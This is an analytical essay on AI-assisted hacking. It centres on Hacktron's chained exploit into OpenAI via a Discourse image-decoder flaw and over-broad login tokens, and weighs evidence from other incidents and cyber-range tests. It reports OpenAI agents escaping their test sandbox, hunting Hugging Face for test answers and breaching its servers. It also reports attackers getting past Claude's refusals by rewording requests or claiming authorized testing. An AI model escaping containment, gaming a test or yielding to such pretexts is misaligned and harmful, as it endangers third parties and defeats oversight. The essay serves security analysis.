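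| July 25, 22:49 | OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the problem on its side |
| July 25, no time given | The researchers reported the forum flaw to Discourse through HackerOne |
| July 26 | Discourse replied |
| July 27 | Discourse had a fix ready and added sandboxing |
| July 28 | Discourse published its advisory |
| September 1 | OpenAI paid $6,500 and marked the report as resolved |

The researchers entered the employees' accounts several hours after first reporting the problem, when they had already confirmed that the forum flaw affected other OpenAI products. Arguably, they should have stopped at that point, because OpenAI had enough information to act on and the employees had not agreed to take part in a test. They went on because they wanted to show the practical impact. That reason has some merit, since companies receive many reports of theoretical dangers and tend to deal first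 with the ones that come with proof. The researchers also wrote to friends at OpenAI on X, so they were clearly not trying to hide the second stage.

OpenAI's confirmation came on a Saturday, roughly 14 hours after the first report and about seven hours after the researchers stopped testing. Antipov reports that the company then narrowed the rights of the forum's tokens, canceled the affected ones and ended the sessions that people had opened with them. It had to cancel the affected tokens because somebody may already have copied them, and narrowing the rights of new tokens would not restrict the old ones.

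Discourse replaced the vulnerable version of libheif and issued the fix for four of its release lines (2026.1.6, 2026.5.2, 2026.6.1 and 2026.7.0). It also began processing images in a sandbox, an isolated environment that makes it harder for an attacker who takes over the decoder to reach the rest of the server. The sandbox adds defense in depth because it should still contain an attacker when the next flaw in a photo decoder is found.

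Discourse told the *Journal* that it fixed the problem on July 25, the day it learned of it, but the researchers' timeline lists a reply on July 26 and a fix on July 27. Both could be right if Discourse first protected the forums on its own servers and then prepared a patch for everyone else. The difference hardly affected OpenAI's accounts, because once OpenAI had fixed the sign-in system, someone who controlled the forum's server could no longer use it to get into ChatGPT, even if the photo decoder was still vulnerable.

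Both companies acted quickly for an industry where repairs often take weeks, but they started only after somebody reported the flaws. Trent makes the same point about OpenAI, arguing that its speed after the report does not make up for the year in which the decoder's repair went unlabelled or for the design that let a forum login open other accounts. If a less scrupulous group had found the chain first, the repair would have had to wait until somebody noticed the intruders.

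### The size of the award

OpenAI had a good reason to exclude the forum from its bounty program. Discourse, which runs its own bounty program, owned the server, and OpenAI could not authorize outsiders to hack another company's machines.

OpenAI's and Discourse's programs each covered the company's own systems, but the sign-in flaw became visible only where the two companies' systems met. OpenAI's rules put the server holding the forum tokens off limits, so a researcher who followed them could hardly have shown what a stolen token opened. Someone working within Discourse's program would have had no obvious reason to try the tokens on ChatGPT.

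The exclusion may also have put the researchers at some legal risk. OpenAI promises not to take legal action against participants in its program for trying to break into its systems, but such "safe harbor" promises usually cover only tests that follow the program's rules. The researchers were probably relying on the goodwill of OpenAI and Discourse for the forum part of their work.

Critics have objected to the $6,500 award. Trent contrasts it with the value of what an intruder could have reached, and cites Theo Jaffee, who asked how much a buyer who wanted to copy the monorepo would have paid for the same chain. Jaffee suggested either 1,000 times as much, which would be $6.5 million, or $100 million. Neither figure is based on an actual sale. Trent accepts that the right multiple is uncertain and is more concerned about the gap between what bounties pay and what the assets are worth.

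The price a criminal might pay is a poor guide to a fair reward, because no company could match it for every serious flaw and bounties are meant for people who would not sell to criminals anyway. OpenAI was also paying for only one of the two flaws, though it was the one that mattered most to the company. Without it, Trent argues, the flaw in the help forum's image processor would have given no path to OpenAI's private code. Even without the black-market comparison, $6,500 looks low for a finding like that.

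In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). This is about 26 times what the Hacktron team received, although an attack through an excluded forum might not qualify. Whether or not the July break-in prompted the change, higher rewards give researchers more reason to spend time on OpenAI's systems.

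### Who could see the whole chain

At least six organizations maintained the nine links in the chain, and each could see only part of it. libheif's developers knew they had changed some code, but not that OpenAI's forum was using an older copy to open strangers' photographs. Debian's maintainers knew which version they were distributing, but nobody had told them that the newer one contained a security fix. Discourse's staff could examine the container and the server and could have found tokens there, but they could not see which other OpenAI services would accept them. OpenAI's engineers controlled the tokens and the accounts, but the photo decoder ran on another company's machine. Trent observes that nobody in the chain treated the decoder as a security boundary they were responsible for.

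The *Journal* drew a similar lesson, that the complexity of today's computer systems makes them difficult to defend. The break-in supports Sasidharan and Nair on this point. The vulnerable libheif code had been public for at least a year, and anyone could see the forum's login button. OpenAI was protected because nobody had worked out how one could lead to the other, until three people did so with an AI model.

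Complexity is a better excuse for the decoder flaw than for the sign-in flaw. OpenAI issued the tokens and ran the services that wrongly accepted them. An engineer could have tested whether a forum token gave access to ChatGPT without knowing anything about libheif, Debian or ImageMagick. Trent reasonably concludes that a competent security program should have caught the problem. OpenAI's best defense is that its sign-in system connects many services, and the number of pairs to check grows much faster than the number of services.

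There is some evidence that OpenAI had overlooked other problems too. Greg Brockman, its president, said in September that a careful audit of OpenAI's systems had found serious issues, which the company had fixed. On November 6, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that the two companies will examine connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, like the one at the forum's login button.

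## What Claude did and what the researchers did

Claude seems to have contributed least at the forum's login button, although some coverage credits it with the whole attack. Kanchwala, in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, writes that the researchers used Claude to chain two OpenAI flaws. The researchers claimed less for it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked their account against the public advisories and quotes their statement that the hacking was not completely autonomous and that "skilled human guidance remained important".

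| Step | What the researchers did | What an AI model did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Studied AI companies for months and picked OpenAI's forum | – |
| Forming a plan | Suspected that the forum could lead to other OpenAI services | – |
| Finding a way in | Noticed the unusual route that HEIF photographs took | – |
| Finding the decoder flaw | Asked for a check of the installed libheif package | Opus 4.8 found the missing fix |
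| Writing the exploit | Built the test setup and guided the models | Opus 4.8 fell short, Opus 5 succeeded |
| Finding the sign-in flaw | Found that the forum's tokens also worked on ChatGPT | – |
| Proving access | Entered employees' accounts and chose a harmless change | An employee's Codex opened the pull request |
| Stopping | Ended the tests and reported both flaws | – |

The researchers greatly reduced what Claude had to search. OpenAI runs many services, and the forum alone depends on a long list of programs. The researchers narrowed all this to one package, the copy of libheif inside Discourse's container, before they gave Opus 4.8 anything to inspect. Claude would have had a far harder task if it had been given only OpenAI's name, and this case provides no evidence of how well it would have done.

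When Hacktron broke into PostHog, an analytics company whose product it uses, a person again decided what kind of mistake to look for and Claude did the specialized programming. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal describes searching the company's code repositories for a misconfiguration. PostHog was running a web browser on its servers with the browser's protective sandbox switched off. Jaiswal then had Claude write an exploit for a known flaw in that browser, which gave Hacktron access to a machine that could reach PostHog's live database.

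### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

On July 24, the day after it found the missing fix, Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked only with address space layout randomization (ASLR) switched off. With this common protection, the operating system puts a program's data in different places in memory each time the program starts. An attacker can still write past the end of one space, but can't predict what data that will overwrite.

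Discourse leaves ASLR on, so this exploit was of little use against a real forum. The researchers ran several more sessions with Opus 4.8 but had no reliable version. The decoder was still vulnerable, and the forum was safe from them only because the exploit was hard to finish.

Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening. The researchers gave it the same problem, and in about three hours it produced a working exploit for their own Mac. The servers that run Discourse use a different kind of processor and allocate memory differently, so the exploit needed adapting. Cornelißen credits the model with adapting it, while Trent credits the researchers. They may be describing the same sessions, in which a person gave instructions and Claude wrote the code. By the morning of July 25, the exploit worked on a local copy of Discourse. According to Cornelißen, the researchers then let Opus 5 work autonomously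 against Hacktron's own forum on Discourse's hosting service, where it also succeeded. Opus 5 at first refused to write an exploit for use against someone else's live system, but this did not stop the researchers.

Accounts of the speed differ because they include different amounts of work. The three hours cover only the first exploit, on the Mac. Bradbury's report that the researchers had a working exploit overnight also includes the adaptation to Discourse, so it is the better estimate of how long an attacker would have needed.

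The same people gave both models the same problem about a day apart, which makes the comparison unusually direct, though it was not a controlled experiment. By the time Opus 5 started, the researchers had located the flaw, built a test environment for exploits and watched several attempts fail, so they may have set the problem up better the second time. Models also give different results from one session to the next, and Opus 4.8 might have succeeded if the researchers had kept trying. Still, luck and better preparation probably don't explain the whole difference between Opus 4.8's several failed sessions and Opus 5's success in three hours.

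Anthropic charged the same price for Opus 5 as for the weaker Opus 4.8, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Eduard Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek. It sold Opus 5 to the public while withholding another model, Mythos 5, from general release. The case closely fits Sasidharan and Nair's argument, because the difficulty of writing the exploit protected the forum on Friday afternoon but not on Saturday morning, though nobody had changed the forum in between. Neither OpenAI nor Discourse would have had any reason to treat the release of a competitor's or supplier's AI model as a change in the forum's security.

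### Who joined the two flaws

Sasidharan and Nair's argument is about AI tools that combine flaws, so it matters whether Claude combined these two. rootxharsh and colleagues write that "we chained" them and that their research led "us" to the sign-in flaw. The pronoun is weak evidence that the researchers did this without Claude, because they use it in the same sentence about finding the forum flaw, and Claude did much of that work.

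The order of events is better evidence that people designed the chain before Claude wrote any of the exploit. The researchers had a use for control of the forum before they had any way to get it. Trent also says people found the sign-in flaw. Claude could not have found it by reading code, as it found the missing fix, because outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's login system. Claude may have helped with details, such as working out what the tokens were, but the idea of linking the forum to ChatGPT appears to have been human.

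The Hacktron case is therefore weak evidence that AI can discover a chain, and much stronger evidence that AI can make one practical. The distinction matters less to a defender than it may seem. The researchers couldn't use their suspicion about the login until they got into the forum, and other people may have had the same suspicion and given up at that point. If AI makes the hardest link easy, chains that experts have already imagined become usable, even if no model ever thinks of a new one.

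The case would be stronger evidence for the full claim if the model had chosen the route itself. OpenAI reports that this happened in another incident in 2026, when its own models found and chained flaws to reach the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### The bill for the model and for the people

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. These tokens are unrelated to the forum's login tokens. Hacktron reportedly spent less than $3,000 on tokens, but accounts differ on what that covered. Kanchwala says the team spent it on the OpenAI attack. Trent says it was the cost of HEIF Heist, Hacktron's wider campaign against services that use the same family of image decoders.

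Trent's version is more specific and probably right. In either version, the tokens for the OpenAI attack cost less than $3,000, because Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists access to OpenAI's repositories among the campaign's results. If Trent is right, they may have cost far less, since the same sum also paid for attacks on several other large companies' products.

The sum leaves out the researchers' own time. If three people each worked three eight-hour days at $100 to $200 an hour, their labor would cost $7,200 to $14,400, several times the cost of the tokens. That excludes the months they had already spent studying AI companies. An attacker repeating the work would need people with similar skills or a model that could do more of the researchers' part.

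VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* gives a fuller account of both costs for an earlier Hacktron project, in which Pedhapati used Claude Opus to attack an outdated copy of Chromium, the software Google Chrome is built on, inside the chat program Discord. The work took about a week and roughly 20 hours of Pedhapati's guidance. He made 1,765 requests to the model, which used some 2.3 billion tokens and cost around $2,283. At the same hourly rates, his time was worth $2,000 to $4,000, about as much as the model cost or somewhat more.

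It is harder to say how long such an exploit took before. Trent writes that this kind of work used to take a specialist weeks, while Cornelißen says days. For the Hugging Face attack, which involved different flaws, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the models took hours where a skilled person would have needed weeks. These are all estimates, and none comes from timing a specialist on the libheif flaw. Opus 5 took three hours on the first exploit. That is about 27 times faster if the work used to take two working weeks, or 80 hours, and about 11 times faster if it took four working days. Either would be a large change, but it applies only to that step and not to the whole attack.

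Attacking a new target also usually takes longer than three hours. Hacktron says that in its later campaign, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it took roughly one to three days to go from first probing a service to running commands on it. The company says its team led that work and the models assisted. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) stresses that the attacks were not especially easy or efficient. The researchers had to work out which version of the decoder each service used and tailor their images to it, and some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. When a service's code is private, attackers also have no copy to practice on, though by Hacktron's figures this delays them by days rather than months.

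### Whether ordinary negligence explains the breach

Trent objects to treating the break-in as a story about AI. Trent blames two ordinary failures, the missing fix in the forum's decoder and the broad rights of its login tokens. Claude helped write an exploit, but people chose OpenAI as the target, found the sign-in flaw and used it. Trent thinks a company that responds by worrying about Claude will neglect the maintenance that would have protected it.

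Removing each cause in turn tests the objection. Without the sign-in flaw, the researchers would not have got past the help forum, however good their AI model was. Trent is right about this flaw, because fixing it would have stopped every attack that relied on it, whether by people or machines.

The point about patching is weaker. A complete set of repairs would have stopped this exploit, but Hacktron found usable flaws in several generations of libheif, including versions newer than the one that fixed the catalogued flaw. A forum with a more recent decoder might have been safe only until the researchers found another flaw. The people responsible also had little warning. Cornelißen points out that Discourse's dependency files do not list libheif, so a routine scan of them would have missed it. Debian did not distribute a repaired package until August 8, two weeks after the break-in and nearly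 twelve weeks after the catalogued flaw became public. That package also fixed eleven other flaws in libheif.

Without Claude, the researchers were skilled enough that they might have finished the exploit by hand in days or weeks, or found another service that shared OpenAI's login, so AI was not strictly necessary. But by July 24 several of their sessions had failed, and they might equally have moved on to an easier target. Opus 5 let them finish overnight, and that speed can determine whether a small team with many possible targets carries out an attack at all.

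The usual reply to Trent is that lapses like these are everywhere, so who gets hurt depends on how hard they are to find and exploit. HEIF Heist supports this for the decoder. Hacktron reports that the same family of flaws let it run commands in Meta's main products, on Slack and on GitHub Enterprise. The flaws also affected Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, where an attacker did not need an account. Vercel, which makes Next.js, announced that flaw on August 25, a month after the OpenAI break-in. If companies with large security teams had the same weakness, negligence at OpenAI or Discourse can't be the full explanation.

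Trent and Cornelißen both relay Hacktron's observation that Shopify was the only company in the campaign to notice, even though the researchers uploaded thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them. Trent reasonably counts the lack of detection as another failure of basic security. It also means that the attackers' inefficiency gave defenders little protection, because hardly anyone was watching for the crashes.

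Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could break into most networks. He thinks the Hugging Face incident surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's defenses were better. If he is right, the weakness of ordinary networks matters more than the latest model, as Trent argues, but nearly everyone is exposed, as the reply holds. The forum's decoder is a partial counterexample. Opus 4.8 was far newer than any 2025 model and still could not finish that exploit, so some weaknesses became usable only with the next release.

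Trent's conclusion is closer to Sasidharan and Nair's than the title *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI* suggests. Trent accepts the second step of their argument, that turning a known kind of flaw into a working exploit has become far easier. They still disagree, mostly about blame, but a company can be at fault for leaving a flaw in its systems and still face a new danger when attackers can easily check for every such flaw.

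The reply has much less support in the case of the sign-in flaw. HEIF Heist shows that many companies ran vulnerable decoders, but it doesn't show how many let the login for a minor service give access to an important one. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman claims that every company's accumulated technical shortcuts hide significant flaws. That is plausible, but it is a general remark from the president of OpenAI, who has reason to present the company's weaknesses as normal.

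## Whether other attacks and tests show the same pattern

HEIF Heist, Hacktron's search for the same weakness elsewhere, suggests that OpenAI's forum was a fairly ordinary case. Over several months, rootxharsh and colleagues traced libheif to large companies' products and to Ruby on Rails, Astro and Gatsby, which programmers use to build websites. In October, researchers demonstrated a similar attack on WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *WordPress HEIC Attack Can Trigger Remote Code Execution*).

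Hacktron warns that even when an attacker can't use the flaws to take over a server, they may still leak whatever the program has in memory, including other customers' data. It lists one unnamed company where the bug exposed users' login tokens and keys to Amazon's cloud service.

Hacktron introduces its list as things the bug "could have allowed us to" do, so the list may mix break-ins the team carried out with ones it considers possible. Discourse, GitHub and Vercel have published security notices that support the entries for their own products. Hacktron does not say how many services it attacked without success, so nobody can work out a success rate.

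The campaign also relied less on chaining flaws than the OpenAI break-in did. In most of these products a single vulnerable decoder was enough, and people led the work throughout. The campaign shows that a small team with AI help can repeat one difficult step against many large companies. Hacktron compares its findings with ForcedEntry and a 2023 flaw in another image library, libwebp. Researchers linked attacks using both to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Well-funded attackers could therefore break in through image decoders before AI models were any help, and teams with fewer resources can now do the same.

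### The models that broke into Hugging Face

No human chose the target or the route when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, less than two weeks before Hacktron reached OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in happened when a test of how well two models could find and exploit vulnerabilities went wrong. One was an unreleased research model and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, in an environment meant to have no open route to the internet. It switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have in order to see the models' full ability.

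Starting on July 8, agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and went looking for them. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to clusters of machines. They went from running commands on one server to that level of access in less than 13 hours.

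They combined at least three flaws, one in OpenAI's test environment and two in the way Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded data. They also used the exposed credentials, and permissions that let them move from one machine to the next. OpenAI draws a lesson much like Sasidharan and Nair's, warning that agents can join weaknesses into "attack paths that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

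The agents also shared their discoveries by leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, so the agent that found the 14 credentials could pass them to others working on different tasks. This matters for the argument about complexity because a person who maps a large network alone has to remember or rediscover a great deal, while dozens of agents can each explore a part and combine what they learn. The agents also don't have to be paid or trusted.

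People still influenced the attack, though not deliberately. OpenAI found afterward that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for another way, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent.

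Ordinary carelessness also helped the agents. The credentials were publicly accessible, and OpenAI did not act fully on its own warnings. After its monitoring raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, the company closed some of the gaps and resumed the tests on July 7, a day before the agents got out again. It did not connect its models to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

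Some barriers held. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had gained control of one server tried to read the wider cluster's secrets, but the server's limited permissions stopped it. Another agent opened a draft pull request in Hugging Face's private code, but nobody merged it. The Hacktron researchers opened a similar pull request at OpenAI 12 days later.

OpenAI is not a neutral source on the incident, because it was responsible for it and sells models that are worth more if they are seen as skilled. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, which leaves out the earlier alarms.

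Even so, AI models found the attack chain themselves in this incident, unlike in the Hacktron case. An ordinary criminal could not have copied it in July, because the research model was not for sale and OpenAI let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow.

### A low-skilled attacker and fourteen companies

Criminals benefited even without the newest models. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, describes an attacker who installed both coding agents on someone else's server and ran attacks from there. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS. The files included more than 1,000 sessions, with the attacker's instructions and the models' reasoning, and showed that the attacker had broken into at least 14 companies.

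The attacker gave Claude very little direction. Many instructions were as vague as "recon this", a request to gather information about a target. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data. The attacker supplied a target and a cover story, whereas Hacktron's researchers had guided Claude with months of knowledge about OpenAI.

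The attacker usually got the models to comply by pretending that the attacks were authorized security tests. Claude blocked requests as rule violations nine times and Codex did so once, but the attacker could generally get past a refusal by rewording the request. The models were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, at least a generation behind the best available when OALABS published its findings in June 2026.

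Part of the OALABS report covers exploits for publicly known flaws, which attackers can use against unpatched systems. The report does not present these attacks as elaborate chains. It is therefore good evidence that AI replaces skill and labor, but weaker evidence that AI defeats complexity. Many of the 14 companies may have been vulnerable to any competent attacker who made the effort.

It is also unclear what the attacker gained. Claude drafted reports that put a dollar value on the stolen data, and one of them, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by what they might pay. But OALABS found no proof that the attacker sold anything or collected a ransom. Breaking in had become easy for this person, but making money from the data apparently remained hard, which still protects some companies.

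The researchers know about this attacker because the attacker made mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a résumé that included the attacker's full name. More careful criminals leave fewer logs. The same bias affects Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which draws on a larger collection of AI records that attackers left exposed. Talos found that some of these attackers used AI to write malware, some of it very sophisticated. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the hackers in these logs had all levels of skill and relied mostly on closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and can monitor. Hackers who ran a downloaded model on their own machines would be much harder to find.

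### Attacks on simulated networks

Controlled tests avoid this bias, because the testers see the failures as well as the successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of these ranges. AISI has since tested stronger models and built harder ranges.

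| Range | What it simulates | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger controls and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

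The results for the first two ranges come from AISI's tests in spring 2026. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. A more informative result is that Cooling Tower, with 7 steps, remained unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, with 32. The length of a chain is evidently a poor guide to its difficulty, and one unfamiliar industrial machine may delay an attacker longer than a dozen ordinary office computers would.

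Length still matters, because an attack fails if any required step fails. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, an attacker completes n steps with probability rⁿ. Models can retry many steps, so r is the probability of success after retries. At 90% a step, an attacker would finish a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time. Finishing 30% of the time requires about 96.3% a step, and finishing 60% of the time requires about 98.4%. This helps explain why completion rates can jump from one model to the next. In this example, a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks, though it would hardly show on a test of single skills.

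Spending more on the same model also helps, but the returns diminish. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, with no sign of a ceiling. If a tenfold increase in spending brings five more steps, the next five require another tenfold increase. A longer chain is therefore still an obstacle for any one model, and complexity keeps some deterrent value until a better model comes out.

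Zero Energy is the most relevant test because its designers did not plant a way in, as they would in a typical range. A model had to find an attack chain that the builders did not know about, as an attacker on a real network would. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both newer models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6 Astra completed one fewer run because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

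Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't prove the model never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If attempts on real companies cost the same and only one in a hundred worked, each success would cost $5,000 on average.

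AISI's test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 notes that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The mistake can't account for the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same head start.

Although GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into a hardened network alone, it can still be dangerous when a person or another model supplies the difficult part. Hacktron used it in HEIF Heist, with people leading, and at Hugging Face a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a server by repeating a method that the research model had found.

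The safeguards are a difference between AISI's tests and the products people can buy, though the OALABS attacker got around Claude's with little trouble. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that they might take longer to catch up with the latest advances.

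Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, measured similar progress with different tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Some real systems are therefore still beyond these models, and Zero Energy does not show that every network would fall as reliably.

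### A chain in AISI's own cloud

AISI also found a chain in its own cloud platform when it set several models to look for weaknesses there. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. The attack required five separate steps. AISI reports that finding the chain cost less than £150 in tokens and that the whole project cost less than £1,000.

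AISI's engineers could understand the route when they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought routine review would probably have missed it. This is close to a pure example of security through complexity. Although the platform belonged to people who study AI attacks professionally, each user's data had been safe from other users mainly because nobody had thought of taking those five steps in that order. The attack started from a legitimate account, so an outsider would first have needed to gain access.

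### Whether anyone is watching

Live defenders could change these results considerably, because each step an attacker takes could set off an alarm. If each step had a 5% chance of leading a security team to stop the attack, even an attacker who never made a technical mistake would complete 32 steps only 19% of the time. A long chain would then protect the defender again, however well the attacker understood the system.

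Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* gives some evidence for this. The company tested AI attackers against an automated defender that could close connections and change the network's rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network, so in at least one setup they still succeeded more than half the time. Alias Robotics sells security technology and has an obvious interest in the result.

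However, real networks can also lack active defenders. Only Shopify reportedly noticed Hacktron's uploads during HEIF Heist, and Hugging Face detected its intruders only after they had copied private code. AISI's tests may overstate the danger to a bank with analysts on duty all night, but they are probably a fair approximation for a company where security alerts go unread over the weekend.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy results led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted on its harder ranges, to urge organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

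### How most breaches have begun

Surveys of real breaches suggest that complexity was not holding most attackers back in the first place. The best-known, the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by the American phone company Verizon, covered 12,195 confirmed breaches in its 2025 edition, mostly from November 2023 to October 2024. Excluding breaches caused by employees' own errors or misuse, 22% began with stolen or guessed login details, 20% with an exploited vulnerability and 16% with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

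Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found a different order in its M-Trends 2025 report, which covers 2024. Where it could identify the way in, 33% of attacks began with an exploit, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with phishing emails. Neither Mandiant nor Verizon has a random sample of breaches, since Mandiant's data comes from organizations that hire it, often after a serious attack, and Verizon combines records from many contributors.

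Both sets of figures predate the models in the cases above, so they provide a baseline for how attackers behaved when understanding a complicated system still took a great deal of human work. Attackers often avoided that work. Someone who has bought an employee's password can log in as that employee without exploiting a flaw. Many exploits were not ingenious either. Verizon found that organizations had fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as the gateways that employees use to connect from home. Half of those repairs took more than a month.

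This weakens the broad version of Sasidharan and Nair's argument. If most intruders were exploiting avoidable weaknesses, complexity was not the main thing keeping intruders out, so AI can't have removed their main obstacle by overcoming complexity. A company with reused passwords and flaws left unrepaired for a year was already an easy target. AI may bring it more intruders, as it did for the OALABS attacker's victims, but they will mostly exploit the same weaknesses.

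The surveys can't settle the question, though, because Verizon and Mandiant count attacks that succeeded. Attackers deterred by complexity would have given up or never started, and those attempts leave no record.

The categories also describe only the first step. Verizon would probably have filed the Hugging Face incident under stolen credentials, since the agents first got into the company's platform that way, although everything serious happened afterward, through flaws and permissions that they combined. Hacktron's attack on OpenAI would count as an exploited vulnerability, and that category would not show that a second flaw did most of the damage. An intruder with a stolen password still has to find out what it gives access to, so complexity may have limited the harm in many breaches that it did not prevent. In about a third of its cases, Mandiant could not establish how the attackers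 got in.

The other difficulty is that the data arrives late. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, the 2026 edition covers breaches up to October 2025, and attacks from the summer of 2026 will not appear until the spring 2027 edition, which will include only those that somebody has discovered.

Later surveys could at least test Sasidharan and Nair's argument. In Verizon's 2025 figures, 20 of every 100 breaches began with an exploit. If AI tripled those 20 and changed nothing else, there would be 140 breaches, and the exploit share would rise from 20% to 43%. A smaller rise would be hard to interpret because AI also helps criminals write convincing phishing messages, so both kinds of attack could become much more common while their shares stayed almost the same.

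## Whether defenders gain as much from the same tools

Later surveys will also reflect what defenders do with the same models, and defenders start with more information than attackers. The Hacktron researchers had to break into OpenAI's forum to test a suspicion that an OpenAI engineer could have checked with a test account. A company's staff can read its private code and settings, look up who has access to what, and test their own systems without hiding. The main counterargument to Sasidharan and Nair is that, because of these advantages, a tool that makes a complex system easy to understand should help its owner at least as much as an intruder.

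The earlier cost model gives a rough estimate of the difference. At $200 a check, the owner of the 200-component system would have had to spend about $4 million to check all 19,900 pairs, which few companies would consider. At $2 a check, the search costs about $40,000. An attacker who stops at the first open path spends less than half of that on average. But each attacker has to pay for a separate search unless they share what they find, while the owner's search helps against all of them.

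### Flaws that defenders found first

Mozilla reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had helped it find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. Models on general sale have produced useful results too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, had Opus 5.5 restate one of the company's programming toolkits in mathematical form. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs.

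Defenders can also find chains of flaws. OpenAI reports that its researchers used Daybreak Red, a restricted service for advanced security work, to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of V8's protective barriers.

A count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain. One way to estimate that number is to search the same version of a program twice, independently, and count the flaws found both times. Suppose a second search of Firefox had found 100 flaws. If 90 of them were among Mozilla's 271, the estimated total would be roughly 271 × 100 ÷ 90, or about 300, and Mozilla would have removed most of them. If only 10 were, the estimate would be about 2,700, and most would still be open to attackers. Two searches with similar models would probably overlap more than independent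 ones would, making the estimate too low.

Automated searches can also miss flaws that people find. When Pedhapati and sudi were looking for a way into OpenAI's Atlas browser, they ran Hacktron's scanning agent on the code of several OpenAI websites. The agent didn't find anything quickly, and they found the flaw themselves after a few days of what they called painful digging. Models have improved a lot since then, but one clean scan is still weak evidence that code is secure.

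### Proofs for 123 libraries

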